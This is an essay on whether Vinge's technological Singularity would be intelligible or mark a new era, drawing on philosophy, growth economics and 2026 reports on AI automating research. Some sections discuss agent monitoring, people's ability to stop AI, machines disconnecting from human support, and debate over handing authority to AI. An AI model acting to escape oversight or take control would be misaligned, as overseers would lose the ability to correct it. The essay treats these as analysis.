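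Davidson's conclusion is more limited than Nagel's criticism suggests. Davidson held that we could never be in a position to judge that others have concepts radically different from our own, but he also refused to conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme. His argument is about what an interpreter could have grounds to say, and it does not show that people will understand whatever minds they meet.

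Nagel's example of the permanent nine-year-olds shows the gap in Davidson's argument. A philosopher among them could repeat the argument and conclude that nobody has concepts radically different from theirs, while adults nearby were using Maxwell's equations to design radios. In Davidson's defence, the nine-year-olds could translate most of what the adults said about food, weather and boats, so translation would fail only partially. Translation is also unlikely to fail completely for machines trained on human writing.

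Davidson considered whether differences between languages could add up until translation became impossible. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, yet Plutonian might be untranslatable into English. He asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything, since we might have misunderstood the Saturnian.

People may be in such a chain if they ask one AI to explain a more capable one. They could then use a test that Davidson did not mention, which is to check translated predictions against events. If the Saturnian reports that a Plutonian text forecasts earthquakes, and the earthquakes happen on the stated days, people have good evidence that the text means something and that the Saturnian can read it. They would then have grounds to believe in a language they could not translate themselves.

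### True sentences that people cannot understand

Edward found a way for Davidson and Nagel both to be right, using the example of a child who knows how to play chess. The child watches a game in which one player resigns. The players show on the board how the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child cannot follow. Further tests show that the child can understand simpler checkmates but will never understand ones like this.

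The child knows every concept in the explanation, such as kings and moves, but has trouble keeping the whole explanation in mind. If the loser has three possible replies at each of three turns, the explanation has to cover 27 lines of play. The child can follow each move and still not see that all 27 lines end in checkmate.

Superior beings might likewise state truths that we could translate word for word into English but never understand. Edward used this possibility to defend Davidson against Nagel's charge of idealism, which was that Davidson made reality depend on human minds. Davidson could accept that we cannot understand some truths, provided that our language can express them. His argument therefore does not refute Vinge, because a superhuman mind's thoughts could be translatable but still incomprehensible. If they are incomprehensible because of their complexity, though, Deutsch's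 remedy of paper and computers may help.

Partial failure of translation is enough to support Vinge's mild claim from 1998 that a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable". Whether it supports the strong claim depends on what can't be translated. Suppose a superhuman planner proposes a dam. It can tell people how high the dam will be and whose houses will flood, but it chose the site using a quantity for which they have no concept. They can still object to losing the houses. They can also check whether dams that score well on this quantity last longer, much as sailors relied on barometers without knowing why falling pressure brings storms.

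If the missing concept were instead part of the planner's ultimate aim, people might understand almost everything it said and still not know what it was trying to achieve. A few failures of translation could therefore matter more than many. Even then, people would differ from goldfish because they could tell where their understanding stopped.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University in Britain, took up Vinge's essay directly and asked what would make a being posthuman. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he rejected two familiar answers. The first is that posthumans would lack some property essential to being human. Roden saw no use for such essences in the best scientific explanations of how living things and societies arose. The second, proposed by Bostrom, is that a posthuman has at least one central capacity far above the human maximum. Roden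 objected that a posthuman might lose some capacities and gain others for which we have no concepts. For example, beings who shared their thoughts directly, in a medium richer than words, might give up language and with it the kind of belief that a sentence can express.

His own definition of the posthuman is based on independence. He distinguished the biological species from the "Wide Human", the network of people, domestic animals, languages, institutions and machines that sustain one another. Mobile phones and toothbrushes are both part of this network. A "wide descendant" is anything that the network produces by a technical process, directly or through earlier wide descendants. It becomes posthuman when technical changes enable it to leave the network and function on its own. Its wide descendants are then posthuman too.

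Roden compared disconnection to the way a new species forms. Biologists often treat two populations as separate species when they no longer interbreed, without looking for an essence that one has and the other lacks. Disconnection could also be gradual or incomplete.

In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) calls posthumans "feral technological entities" and adds that only agents can qualify. Without this condition, discarded phones would also count as posthuman.

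Under this definition, a machine's intelligence doesn't determine whether it is posthuman. A machine that was more intelligent than any person but relied on people for electricity and spare parts would still belong to the Wide Human. A much less intelligent robot that mined its own materials, repaired itself and built copies of itself in a desert might be posthuman. The AI systems of 2026 have not disconnected, since people still build, power and maintain the computers they run on. Roden's definition therefore fits the end of human control better than the arrival of superior intelligence, and by itself it implies nothing about whether people could understand a posthuman.

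In the 2013 essay, Roden saw no grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle. He reasoned that a permanent inability to understand them would have to be part of a human essence, and that there are no such essences. This is a weak argument, because a limit can follow from the way something is built. A pocket calculator with eight digits cannot display a nine-digit number, and explaining this doesn't require an essence of calculators. Roden gave a better reason for hope when he suggested that the technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens able to think in both the human and the posthuman way.

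### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

How strange posthumans could be depends on what counts as an agent. The position Roden calls bounded posthumanism bases the conditions for agency on human life. His example is the philosopher Daryl Wennemann, who holds that a true agent is a person, able to answer for its reasons and to belong to a moral community. If so, posthumans would be social and would probably use language, however odd their bodies, and people could expect to talk with them.

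Unbounded posthumanism drops these conditions. In Roden's first version, an agent is only a system that maintains itself by exploiting the world around it. His later version drops the self-maintenance requirement too and gives no general theory of what an agent is.

Some followers of Kant would reply that every agent has to live in a common world, so posthumans might interpret it differently, but their interpretation would still be accessible to us. Roden developed his position in the 2014 book *Posthuman Life*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he answers that some experience is "dark", meaning that it affects what people feel or do without helping them to describe it. For instance, people can see that two very similar shades of blue differ when they are side by side, but cannot remember the difference later. Time seems to flow continuously, but nobody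 can attend to it closely enough to check. If people know so little about the structure of their own experience, they cannot deduce from it what every possible mind must share.

This counts against the claim that all minds must experience the world alike, but the physical constraint still applies. Anything that survives outside the human network has to obtain energy, replace worn parts and cope with the same storms and shortages as everyone else. An observer could predict that it would defend its energy sources, even with no idea what its experience was like.

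A shared physical world is also enough for Davidson's interpreter to start. If a posthuman sends the same signal whenever a storm approaches, the interpreter can guess what the signal means and test the guess against the next storm. The method fails if posthumans send no signals, or if most of their signals concern things that people cannot detect. People could also know that an agent needs energy without knowing what it wants the energy for.

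In his later version, Roden questions the physical constraint by asking why posthumans should have any fixed boundary or operating limits to maintain. But to be posthuman, a thing has to keep going outside the human network, and it is hard to see how something that preserved nothing of itself could do that. Roden accepts that, without a theory of agency, the disconnection thesis gives no way to tell when a disconnection has happened. An observer could not then distinguish a world full of incomprehensible posthumans from a world with none.

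### Agents that rewrite themselves

Roden's most detailed example of a mind that people could not interpret is the "hyperplastic" agent, which can change any part of itself as finely as it likes without losing its agency or its ability to make further changes. A hyperplastic agent with unpleasant memories of the taste of milk would find and cut the connections responsible, whereas a person might need hours of therapy to get over such memories.

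Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015), builds the argument on another of Davidson's doctrines, that every mental event is also a physical event but no strict laws link the mental description to the physical one:

1. A hyperplastic agent changes its mind by changing its physical parts.
2. No strict law connects a given physical change with what the agent will believe or want afterwards.
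3. Human beings manage with rough rules, such as "I will go on believing this unless I find evidence against it". The rules work because human brains keep the same basic design, whereas a hyperplastic agent's design may change at any time.
4. So nobody, including the agent itself, can predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires.
5. Davidson's method of interpretation works by attributing beliefs and desires, so it fails for such an agent.

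The argument does too little to show that the agent will make the changes it can make. An agent with a long-term goal has good reason to leave alone the parts of itself that hold the goal, and to test other changes on a copy first. Roden took the idea of hyperplasticity from a 2008 essay by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that self-improving systems would try to preserve their goals. Such a system would stay stable in the ways that matter most for interpreting it. A system that rewrote itself carelessly could not rely on its own plans, so it would be unlikely to take over the direction of history.

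Davidson might add that a thing without beliefs has no concepts either, so it cannot be an example of a mind with alien concepts. People would still have to deal with it, as they deal with floods. Roden concludes that people could not understand hyperplastic agents without giving up the framework of beliefs and desires. But he expects the agents to plan their own changes in physical terms, and people might learn to understand them in those terms too. He later called the example "salutary not demonstrative", and acknowledged that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours.

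### Learning about posthumans by making them

Roden's practical conclusion starts from a dilemma. People whose technology might produce posthumans ought to consider whether the result would be good. If posthumans are very different from us, this may be impossible to judge in advance, but ignoring the question would be irresponsible.

Roden argued that the important features of a disconnection would emerge only as it happened. He compared this to nineteenth-century logic, in which George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed formal languages that later shaped computer programming, though nobody at the time could have predicted the industries that would result. He thought that after one disconnection, observers could begin to predict similar ones. He concluded that if we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we have an interest in making them or becoming them.

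He anticipated the objection that people should avoid a step that might go very badly. He argued that a rule forbidding every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly all of them, as well as giving up existing ones. A more reasonable rule would require some evidence of harm, and he thought such evidence would appear only when the technology was almost ready. He therefore thought that trying to create posthumans is compatible with sensible caution.

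But even when only one experiment would answer a question, people have an interest in carrying it out only if the answer is worth the harm it might do and they can use what they learn. Nobody has an interest in starting a nuclear war to learn how many people would survive. Posthumans would by definition be able to manage without human support, so people who disliked the result might have no way to undo it. If disconnection can be gradual, as Roden says, people could also learn from machines that were only slightly independent and stop there.

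Stopping may be difficult in practice because, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, people may not realise they are going through a transition until it is over. This difficulty supports caution at least as much as it supports Roden's proposal.

### Transformative experience

Someone who made a posthuman could study its body, behaviour and effects on the world, but only someone who became posthuman would find out what that life is like.

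The philosopher L. A. Paul examined this kind of knowledge in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach people something they could not have learned any other way. Some also change what a person cares about. Having a first child may do both. In Paul's best-known example, you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already become vampires, and they tell you that they love their new lives and that you cannot understand what it is like while you are still human.

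Paul's main point concerns rational choice, where the standard method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. If your human life is worth 50 on some scale, and living as a vampire would be worth V, you can compare the two. If the change succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves you with a life worth nothing, becoming a vampire is the better choice when 0.9 × V is more than 50, which means V must be above about 56. But you cannot imagine the life well enough to say whether V is 20 or 200. Friends who have become vampires can't reliably tell you, because the change has altered what they value. Paul suggests that in such cases people can choose only whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

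Posthuman life could easily be unimaginable in this sense. Roden allows that posthumans might have experiences so different from ours that we cannot imagine living as they do. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, Nagel had already asked readers to regard human experience as one kind among many, including kinds that we may be unable to imagine.

Paul's example does not support the claim that such a life would be unpredictable. If fifty friends have become vampires and all are glad, you can be fairly sure that you would be glad too, and you can predict that you would avoid sunlight. The example also does not support the claim that the life would be incomprehensible, since a vampire physiologist could explain how vampires digest blood and you could follow every word. You lack acquaintance with the life, but you can still know a great many facts about it.

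But it does raise a problem for Roden's proposal that people might evaluate posthuman life by becoming posthuman. The vampires' enthusiasm shows that being a vampire suits vampires, and posthumans' contentment would likewise show that posthuman life suits posthumans. A posthuman who remembered being human could compare the two lives from experience, which no human could do, but would judge them by posthuman values.

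## What would make the change a break between historical eras

Becoming a vampire or a posthuman would divide a person's life into a before and an after. Vinge made a similar claim about history when he wrote that the human era would end.

A change can be very large without starting a new era. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed tens of millions of people, yet within a few years the world's population and output were growing much as before. Farming altered how fast populations could grow, who held power and what most people did all day. An epochal change, as opposed to a merely large one, therefore alters how later changes happen. Four criteria help to identify one:

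- Pace: history permanently speeds up or slows down.
- Irreversibility: people cannot return to the earlier way of life, or could do so only at a terrible cost.
- Driver: someone or something new makes the events happen.
- Opacity: people living before the change could not have foreseen or understood what followed.

Vinge's claim depends mostly on the last two. Economists have paid more attention to pace, because they can measure it.

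### Growth modes

Hanson gave the most exact account of a change in the pace of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he later revised, he divided two million years of world output into a few long periods, or modes. Output has a fixed doubling time in each mode until a faster mode takes over. By this test, even the invention of writing was a large change but not a break between eras, because it happened within the farming mode and did not alter its growth rate. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson wrote that the causes that did alter the rate "can be counted on the fingers of one hand".

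His preferred version of the model has three human modes, and he extrapolated a fourth:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | About 150 times, compared with the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |
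| Next mode, if there is one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Within a century | 144 to 246 times |

The last row comes from dividing 6.3 years by 246, which gives 1.3 weeks, and by 144, which gives 2.3 weeks. Hanson worked through a case in which a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the whole period from two million BCE to 2040.

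The narrow range looks far more precise than three cases can justify. Even if every transition is a random draw from the same distribution, the fourth has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three, because each of the four is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. One of the three is also a doubtful comparison, since Hanson had to treat the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as if it were economic growth.

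The result also depends on the form of the model. Hanson's other version adds four exponential curves and fits the data almost as well, but it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* had given a range of one month to four years.

The extrapolation relies on a 6.3-year doubling time that nobody has yet observed. Hanson explained that the economy was in the middle of a long, slow transition and was still doubling about every 15 years. But his figures imply that growth should have risen to between 5% and 6% a year by 2020. They also imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

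The model did better in a test that Hanson ran on older data. With only figures up to 1900, the version with four curves predicted a 35-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, and the actual increase was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted a 22-fold increase, mainly because it placed the full arrival of industry in 2060. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he acknowledged that the data for the early eras are "pretty poor".

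Hanson's model still matters for the idea of an era because it allows for breaks between eras. If growth speeds up along one smooth curve, as in Roodman's model of world output, every period is a little faster than the last and any line between eras is arbitrary. Hanson's curve fitted the data more closely than a simple hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. But its additional adjustable parameters would improve the fit in any case, so the comparison does not settle whether history moves in steps.

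A transition can also be gradual. In Hanson's estimates, farming replaced hunting fairly sharply, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. The shift from farming to industry took much longer because the two helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools. By this reasoning, a new mode would arrive more abruptly if machines replaced human workers than if machines made them more productive.

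People would not always notice a change in growth large enough to start a new era. When output doubles every 909 years, it grows by less than 5% in a 60-year life, so the first farmers could not have detected from economic growth that they had started one.

### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More, who doubted at the 1998 symposium that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, also doubted that it would quickly transform the world. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, he argued, its effects would be continuous, because it would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and organisations to change anything, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to redesign the way they worked.

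Hanson added that a gain in intelligence need not raise the growth rate. Suppose AI does a fifth of the economy's work instantly and for nothing. The same output now takes 80% of the effort, so total output can rise by a quarter. If this happens over 20 years, it adds about 1.1 percentage points to growth each year and then stops. Growth would stay high only if AI kept taking over more of the work or kept making the rest more productive.

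Hal Finney wrote on the Extropians list that growth might be the wrong measure. He thought laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, and some people would push ahead while others held back, which he called "social shear". Hanson replied that economies have always had more ideas than they could use.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case for a gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow changes organisations make to use them. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains took decades, because owners first had to give each machine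 its own motor and rearrange the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similarly gradual pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

Some evidence from 2026 supports them. *Our latest work*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a November test that gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead its index of AI capabilities. A model can therefore score highly on benchmarks and still have limited ability to do somebody's job.

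Mathematics is a counterexample, because a proof needs no factory, customers or regulator's permission, and the field changed within months. AI research is an intermediate case, since it consists largely of writing code and running experiments but also needs chips, electricity and investors. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI improves itself and only the supply of computing power limits the pace. More expected human collaborators to slow everything down. In this scenario they would no longer slow research, but they would still slow the building of hospitals and power stations.

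The surge More describes could itself begin a new historical era. Industrialization transformed the world through continuous growth, with firms, banks and governments in place throughout. His argument counts strongly against a transformation within days or weeks, but much less against a new era that takes thirty years to arrive.

### Whether people could go back

A change becomes irreversible in practice when too much depends on it, as farming did once populations had outgrown what hunting and gathering could feed. If hunting and gathering could support only the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BCE, returning to it now would leave about one person in two thousand alive.

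Irreversibility matters for a break between eras because a new pace or driver of history that people could easily give up would be only an episode. But irreversibility alone does not mark a new era. The extinction of the dodo was permanent, and history went on much as before.

By this standard, AI had not yet produced a break in late 2026. Its makers could still switch it off, and most firms that depended on it had worked without it a few years earlier. Stopping would have slowed research, reduced profits and caused a great deal of disruption, but nothing like famine. Anthropic has said the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, which presupposes that doing so was still possible.

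Competition makes stopping harder than this comparison implies. Vinge argued in 1993 that a company or country that gives up AI alone may lose its position to one that does not. Early farmers faced the same problem. They could have gone back to hunting while their numbers were small, but they risked losing their land to neighbours who kept farming and multiplied. A change may therefore become politically hard to reverse long before anyone's survival depends on it.

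### Who or what drives events

Vinge wrote of the end of the human era, meaning that humans would stop being the ones who make history. This could happen even if people remained numerous and comfortable. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors".

"Driving" events can mean doing the work, choosing the goals or having the power to stop the work. On a galley, the rowers move the ship, the captain decides where it goes, and the owner can order it back. Oxen and steam engines did much of the work of earlier eras without choosing any goals, so we can't tell who is driving history just from the share of work that machines do.

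The best figures on how far AI has taken over come from AI research, where Good expected the intelligence explosion to begin. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the number:

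1. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from the company's work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. They sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

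Claude worked entirely on its own in none of the categories. It collaborated with people or did more in over 90% of the work.

One weakness of Anthropic's 26% figure is that a model rated the contribution of models like itself, and two copies of Claude may share the same misjudgements. Another is that the figure measures the share of work done rather than influence, and one decision about what to train next may matter more than a thousand routine tasks. The rise since February is more informative than the 26% itself, if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

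An outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives some support. METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. According to the website Globaia, it concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed, with some uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them.

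Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers.

People still chose the main goals in 2026, but AI had begun to make some of the smaller choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, when a researcher had to decide what to try next. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Research consists largely of such decisions, so a machine that made most of them would have considerable influence over the direction of the work, even if a person had set the original question.

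Much of the supervision is automatic as well. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system screened each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Other software reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 went to human reviewers. People can stop the agents, but they rely on automated monitoring to identify when they should.

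#### The dispute of November 2026

A public argument began in November over whether people should hand over more of these decisions. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will give authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse it that authority. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that machines drive more safely. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, as saying in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

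Critics fear that each such step makes the next one easier, until people have given up control of their future. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He argued that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if another arrangement would be more efficient (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused Mills of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products as his company. Axios, which had published Mills's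 article, stood by it. Mills's article had quoted Amodei as saying that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task but less clear for a million. Suppose that elected politicians write the rules on lending while a machine decides every loan application. The politicians still govern, but the machine's judgement affects which towns gain new businesses and which decline. Many such decisions can add up to a change of driver, even though no parliament voted for it.

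The executives agreed on more than their language suggests. None of them proposed that AI should rule, and all of them sold systems that take over more work. They also agreed that people were still in charge, so Vinge's condition had not been met in November 2026. But they were debating it as a decision for the near future, whereas Vinge's critics in 1998 had mostly treated it as speculation.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

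People might stay formally in charge but no longer understand what was happening. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. This is the opacity criterion, although Harari is describing people who live through the change and Vinge usually meant people who live before it.

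Hans Moravec replied to Vinge in 1982 that the transition would look smooth to anyone who took part in it. A person who improved along with the machines would only ever face slightly unfamiliar things, while someone who slept through thirty years of the change would wake to a world that made no sense. Both would have lived through the same events, so the break would lie in the relation between the observer and the world.

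People would need time to improve along with the machines, however, and Vinge, in his 2008 conversation with Orban, did not rule out what he called a hard takeoff, in which the whole transition happens in about a hundred hours. He suggested that to other animals, even Stone Age hunters must have seemed to change their methods impossibly fast. He also mentioned the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread to most of the world's vulnerable computers within about 20 minutes. Nobody could learn new concepts or test an improvement to the brain at that speed, so Moravec's reply applies to a transition that takes decades but not to a hard takeoff.

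Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 symposium, proposed replacing "Singularity" with "Concept Horizon". He liked the term because a horizon depends on the observer, can be approached from many directions and has an "ever-elusive position", moving ahead as the observer does. Chislenko thought that most people were already past the point where they could predict how civilisation would develop, since nobody had a good model of it. To them, a future full of smarter people and machines would look faster than the present but about as confusing.

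The limit of prediction can keep moving forward as people approach it and still get closer in time. If people can usefully foresee the world until its economy has doubled twice, they can see 30 years ahead when the doubling time is 15 years, but less than five weeks ahead when it is Hanson's 2.3 weeks. They would still be able to foresee the same amount of change, but they could no longer plan a career, a bridge or a child's education.

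The distant future has always been hard to predict. A hunter in 10,000 BCE could not have foreseen a stock exchange, nor an English farmer in 1700 an airport. The coming change would stand out from earlier ones only if useful forecasts started to fail over much shorter periods.

### Whether forecasts of AI are getting worse

Forecasts of AI have often been badly wrong, but the errors do not show that forecasting is getting steadily worse. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI would have in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%.

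In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with outstanding records gave it a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored better than either group's forecast on that question.

The next well-known forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate AI research. When they graded its predictions for 2025 early the next year, the measurable ones had come true at about 65% of the expected pace. The scenario also predicted that AI assistants would make the leading laboratory's progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. METR's October range for Anthropic,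 1.3 to 3 times, includes that figure, though METR was measuring something slightly different.

Simple extrapolation erred in the opposite direction. METR estimates the length of task that an AI can do reliably, measured by how long a person would need. According to The Next Web, this length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, and the earlier trend was for it to double every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached about 45 minutes two years later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, able to work for "at least" 16 hours, about twenty times as long as the trend implied. Even doubling every four months, the faster pace that METR later measured, would have given only a little over four hours.

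Progress had sped up, which explains much of the error. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures. Those three mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth had too little early data to rule out an acceleration.

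The forecasters therefore got the timing wrong, but they understood what they were predicting. Everyone on the 2022 panel knew what a gold medal was. In Vinge's stronger version of the Singularity, however, people would not know which questions to ask.

A proper test would ask similar forecasters the same kind of question every year, always one year ahead, and check whether they still beat a simple trend or a guess. Rapid progress makes this difficult because the questions soon become too easy to measure further gains. FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted about fourteen months before a model solved nearly all of it, and METR said the 16-hour result was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Some forecasts will take much longer to judge. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that AI might match human researchers on difficult projects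 lasting months "in under a decade", if trends held.

### Unprecedented change

The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon argues that people have come to expect a new kind of historical change. In his 2019 book *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, he contrasts it with the idea of history that Western thinkers developed in the late eighteenth century. They saw history as a process in which one subject, such as humanity or a nation, develops through stages. The future might be very different from the past, but it would develop out of it as part of the same story.

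Simon argues that, since the Second World War, people have also imagined futures that do not continue human history. A nuclear war could end that history, or machines with greater than human intelligence could begin a new one, with a subject that did not exist before. He calls such changes unprecedented because people do not expect them to develop from earlier conditions. The technological Singularity is one of his main examples.

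On Simon's account, what drives events is the most important of the four criteria. The Industrial Revolution was faster than anything before it, but historians can tell it as part of the history of humanity. If machines started to set their own goals and shape events, a history of humanity would no longer explain the main developments, just as a history of horses cannot explain the twentieth century.

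Simon's theory is about how people imagine the future, though, and they may be wrong. AI has plenty of precedents. Companies build it, investors pay for it, and it learns from centuries of human writing. A future historian might trace every step from the printing press to a superintelligence and find no gap. Simon could accept this and still insist that a new subject had appeared, just as a child is a new person despite having a complete causal history.

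A more common objection is that people in every age have thought their own a turning point. In 1793 the French revolutionaries introduced a calendar that restarted at Year I, and Napoleon abolished it about twelve years later. Chislenko noticed the same habit among people who study trends. They had got excited in turn about population, energy use, space travel and computer memory, usually just before growth in each slowed, and each time they saw all of history as preparation for that explosion.

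The revolutionaries announced a new era that did not last, but people can also miss a new era as it begins. Thomas Malthus, one of the best economists of his day, argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply, just as Britain was beginning to escape that limit.

If people feel that they live at a turning point whether or not they do, the feeling is no evidence either way. The long record of false alarms justifies starting with a low probability. Suppose that one generation in a hundred lives through a real break. Evidence that is fifty times as likely in such a generation as in an ordinary one would raise the probability from 1% to about 34%. Measurements of growth, of who does the work and of who can stop it could provide evidence that strong.

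## What can be said about the world after the Singularity

Vinge called the world after the Singularity unknowable, yet he also made predictions about it. He predicted that minds would copy and merge parts of themselves, and would outgrow an ethics meant for separate people.

The predicted changes would come from faster communication between minds. Reading a 100,000-word book aloud takes about eleven hours. Vinge thought that a connection to the optic nerves might carry a million bits a second, enough to send the same text in about five seconds. At such speeds, two minds could share memories and half-formed thoughts instead of summaries, and it would become hard to tell where one mind ended and the other began.

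Ethical rules would then be hard to apply. A democracy gives each adult one vote, but a voter who could make a thousand copies of herself before an election and merge with them afterwards would be one voter or a thousand, depending on when she was counted. A court would similarly struggle to decide whom to punish if a thief had merged with a dozen innocent minds since the crime. Vinge thought some moral rules might survive, and mentioned one he attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted it is hard to say what a superior mind would gain by following it.

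He also expected machines of roughly human ability to be useful in the new world, perhaps as parts of larger minds. Some might be very humanlike, but so devoted to one task that a person like them would be in a mental hospital today. If ordinary people had died out, which he considered possible, these machines might be the closest thing to humans left. If a person lived indefinitely, he thought, their mind would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years unless it grew. If it grew enough, it might feel no kinship with the person it had once been.

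Vinge based much of this on an analogy with computer networks, so the evidence for it is weak. Still, predicting that minds will probably merge after the Singularity, or that they will probably stay separate, requires some idea of what that era will contain.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge recalled an even bolder conjecture that, after the Singularity, any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and its success could be measured objectively. He then conceded that the physicist Michael Nielsen had given good examples of such goals that are not attainable.

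### What physics and mathematics forbid

In his comment for Hanson's symposium, Nielsen reasoned about the world after the Singularity by ruling out possible futures. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send a message into the past. Nobody has observed either, so Nielsen thought it very likely that no mind, however intelligent, will communicate faster than light.

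This limit would also affect how fast-thinking minds live. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, the delay would feel like more than 18 hours. Such a mind would have a strong reason to keep its parts close together, whatever it was thinking about.

People can also discover new limits without new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that quantum mechanics forbids any machine that copies unknown quantum states, including machines that nobody has designed yet. Their proof used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

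Nielsen's mathematical example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A logic circuit turns a string of 0s and 1s into an output, and a computer can find the output by working through the circuit part by part. In Succinct Circuit Value, the computer has to find the output from only a short rule for building the circuit. If the rule gives each part a label of 300 binary digits, the circuit can have 2^300 parts, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in every case. Nielsen wrote that this had been proved for quantum computers too. No one had proved that in 1998, although most computer scientists would expect it to be true.

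The proof concerns the hardest cases. A superintelligence might solve many circuits by spotting a pattern in the rule, and it might never need to solve the others.

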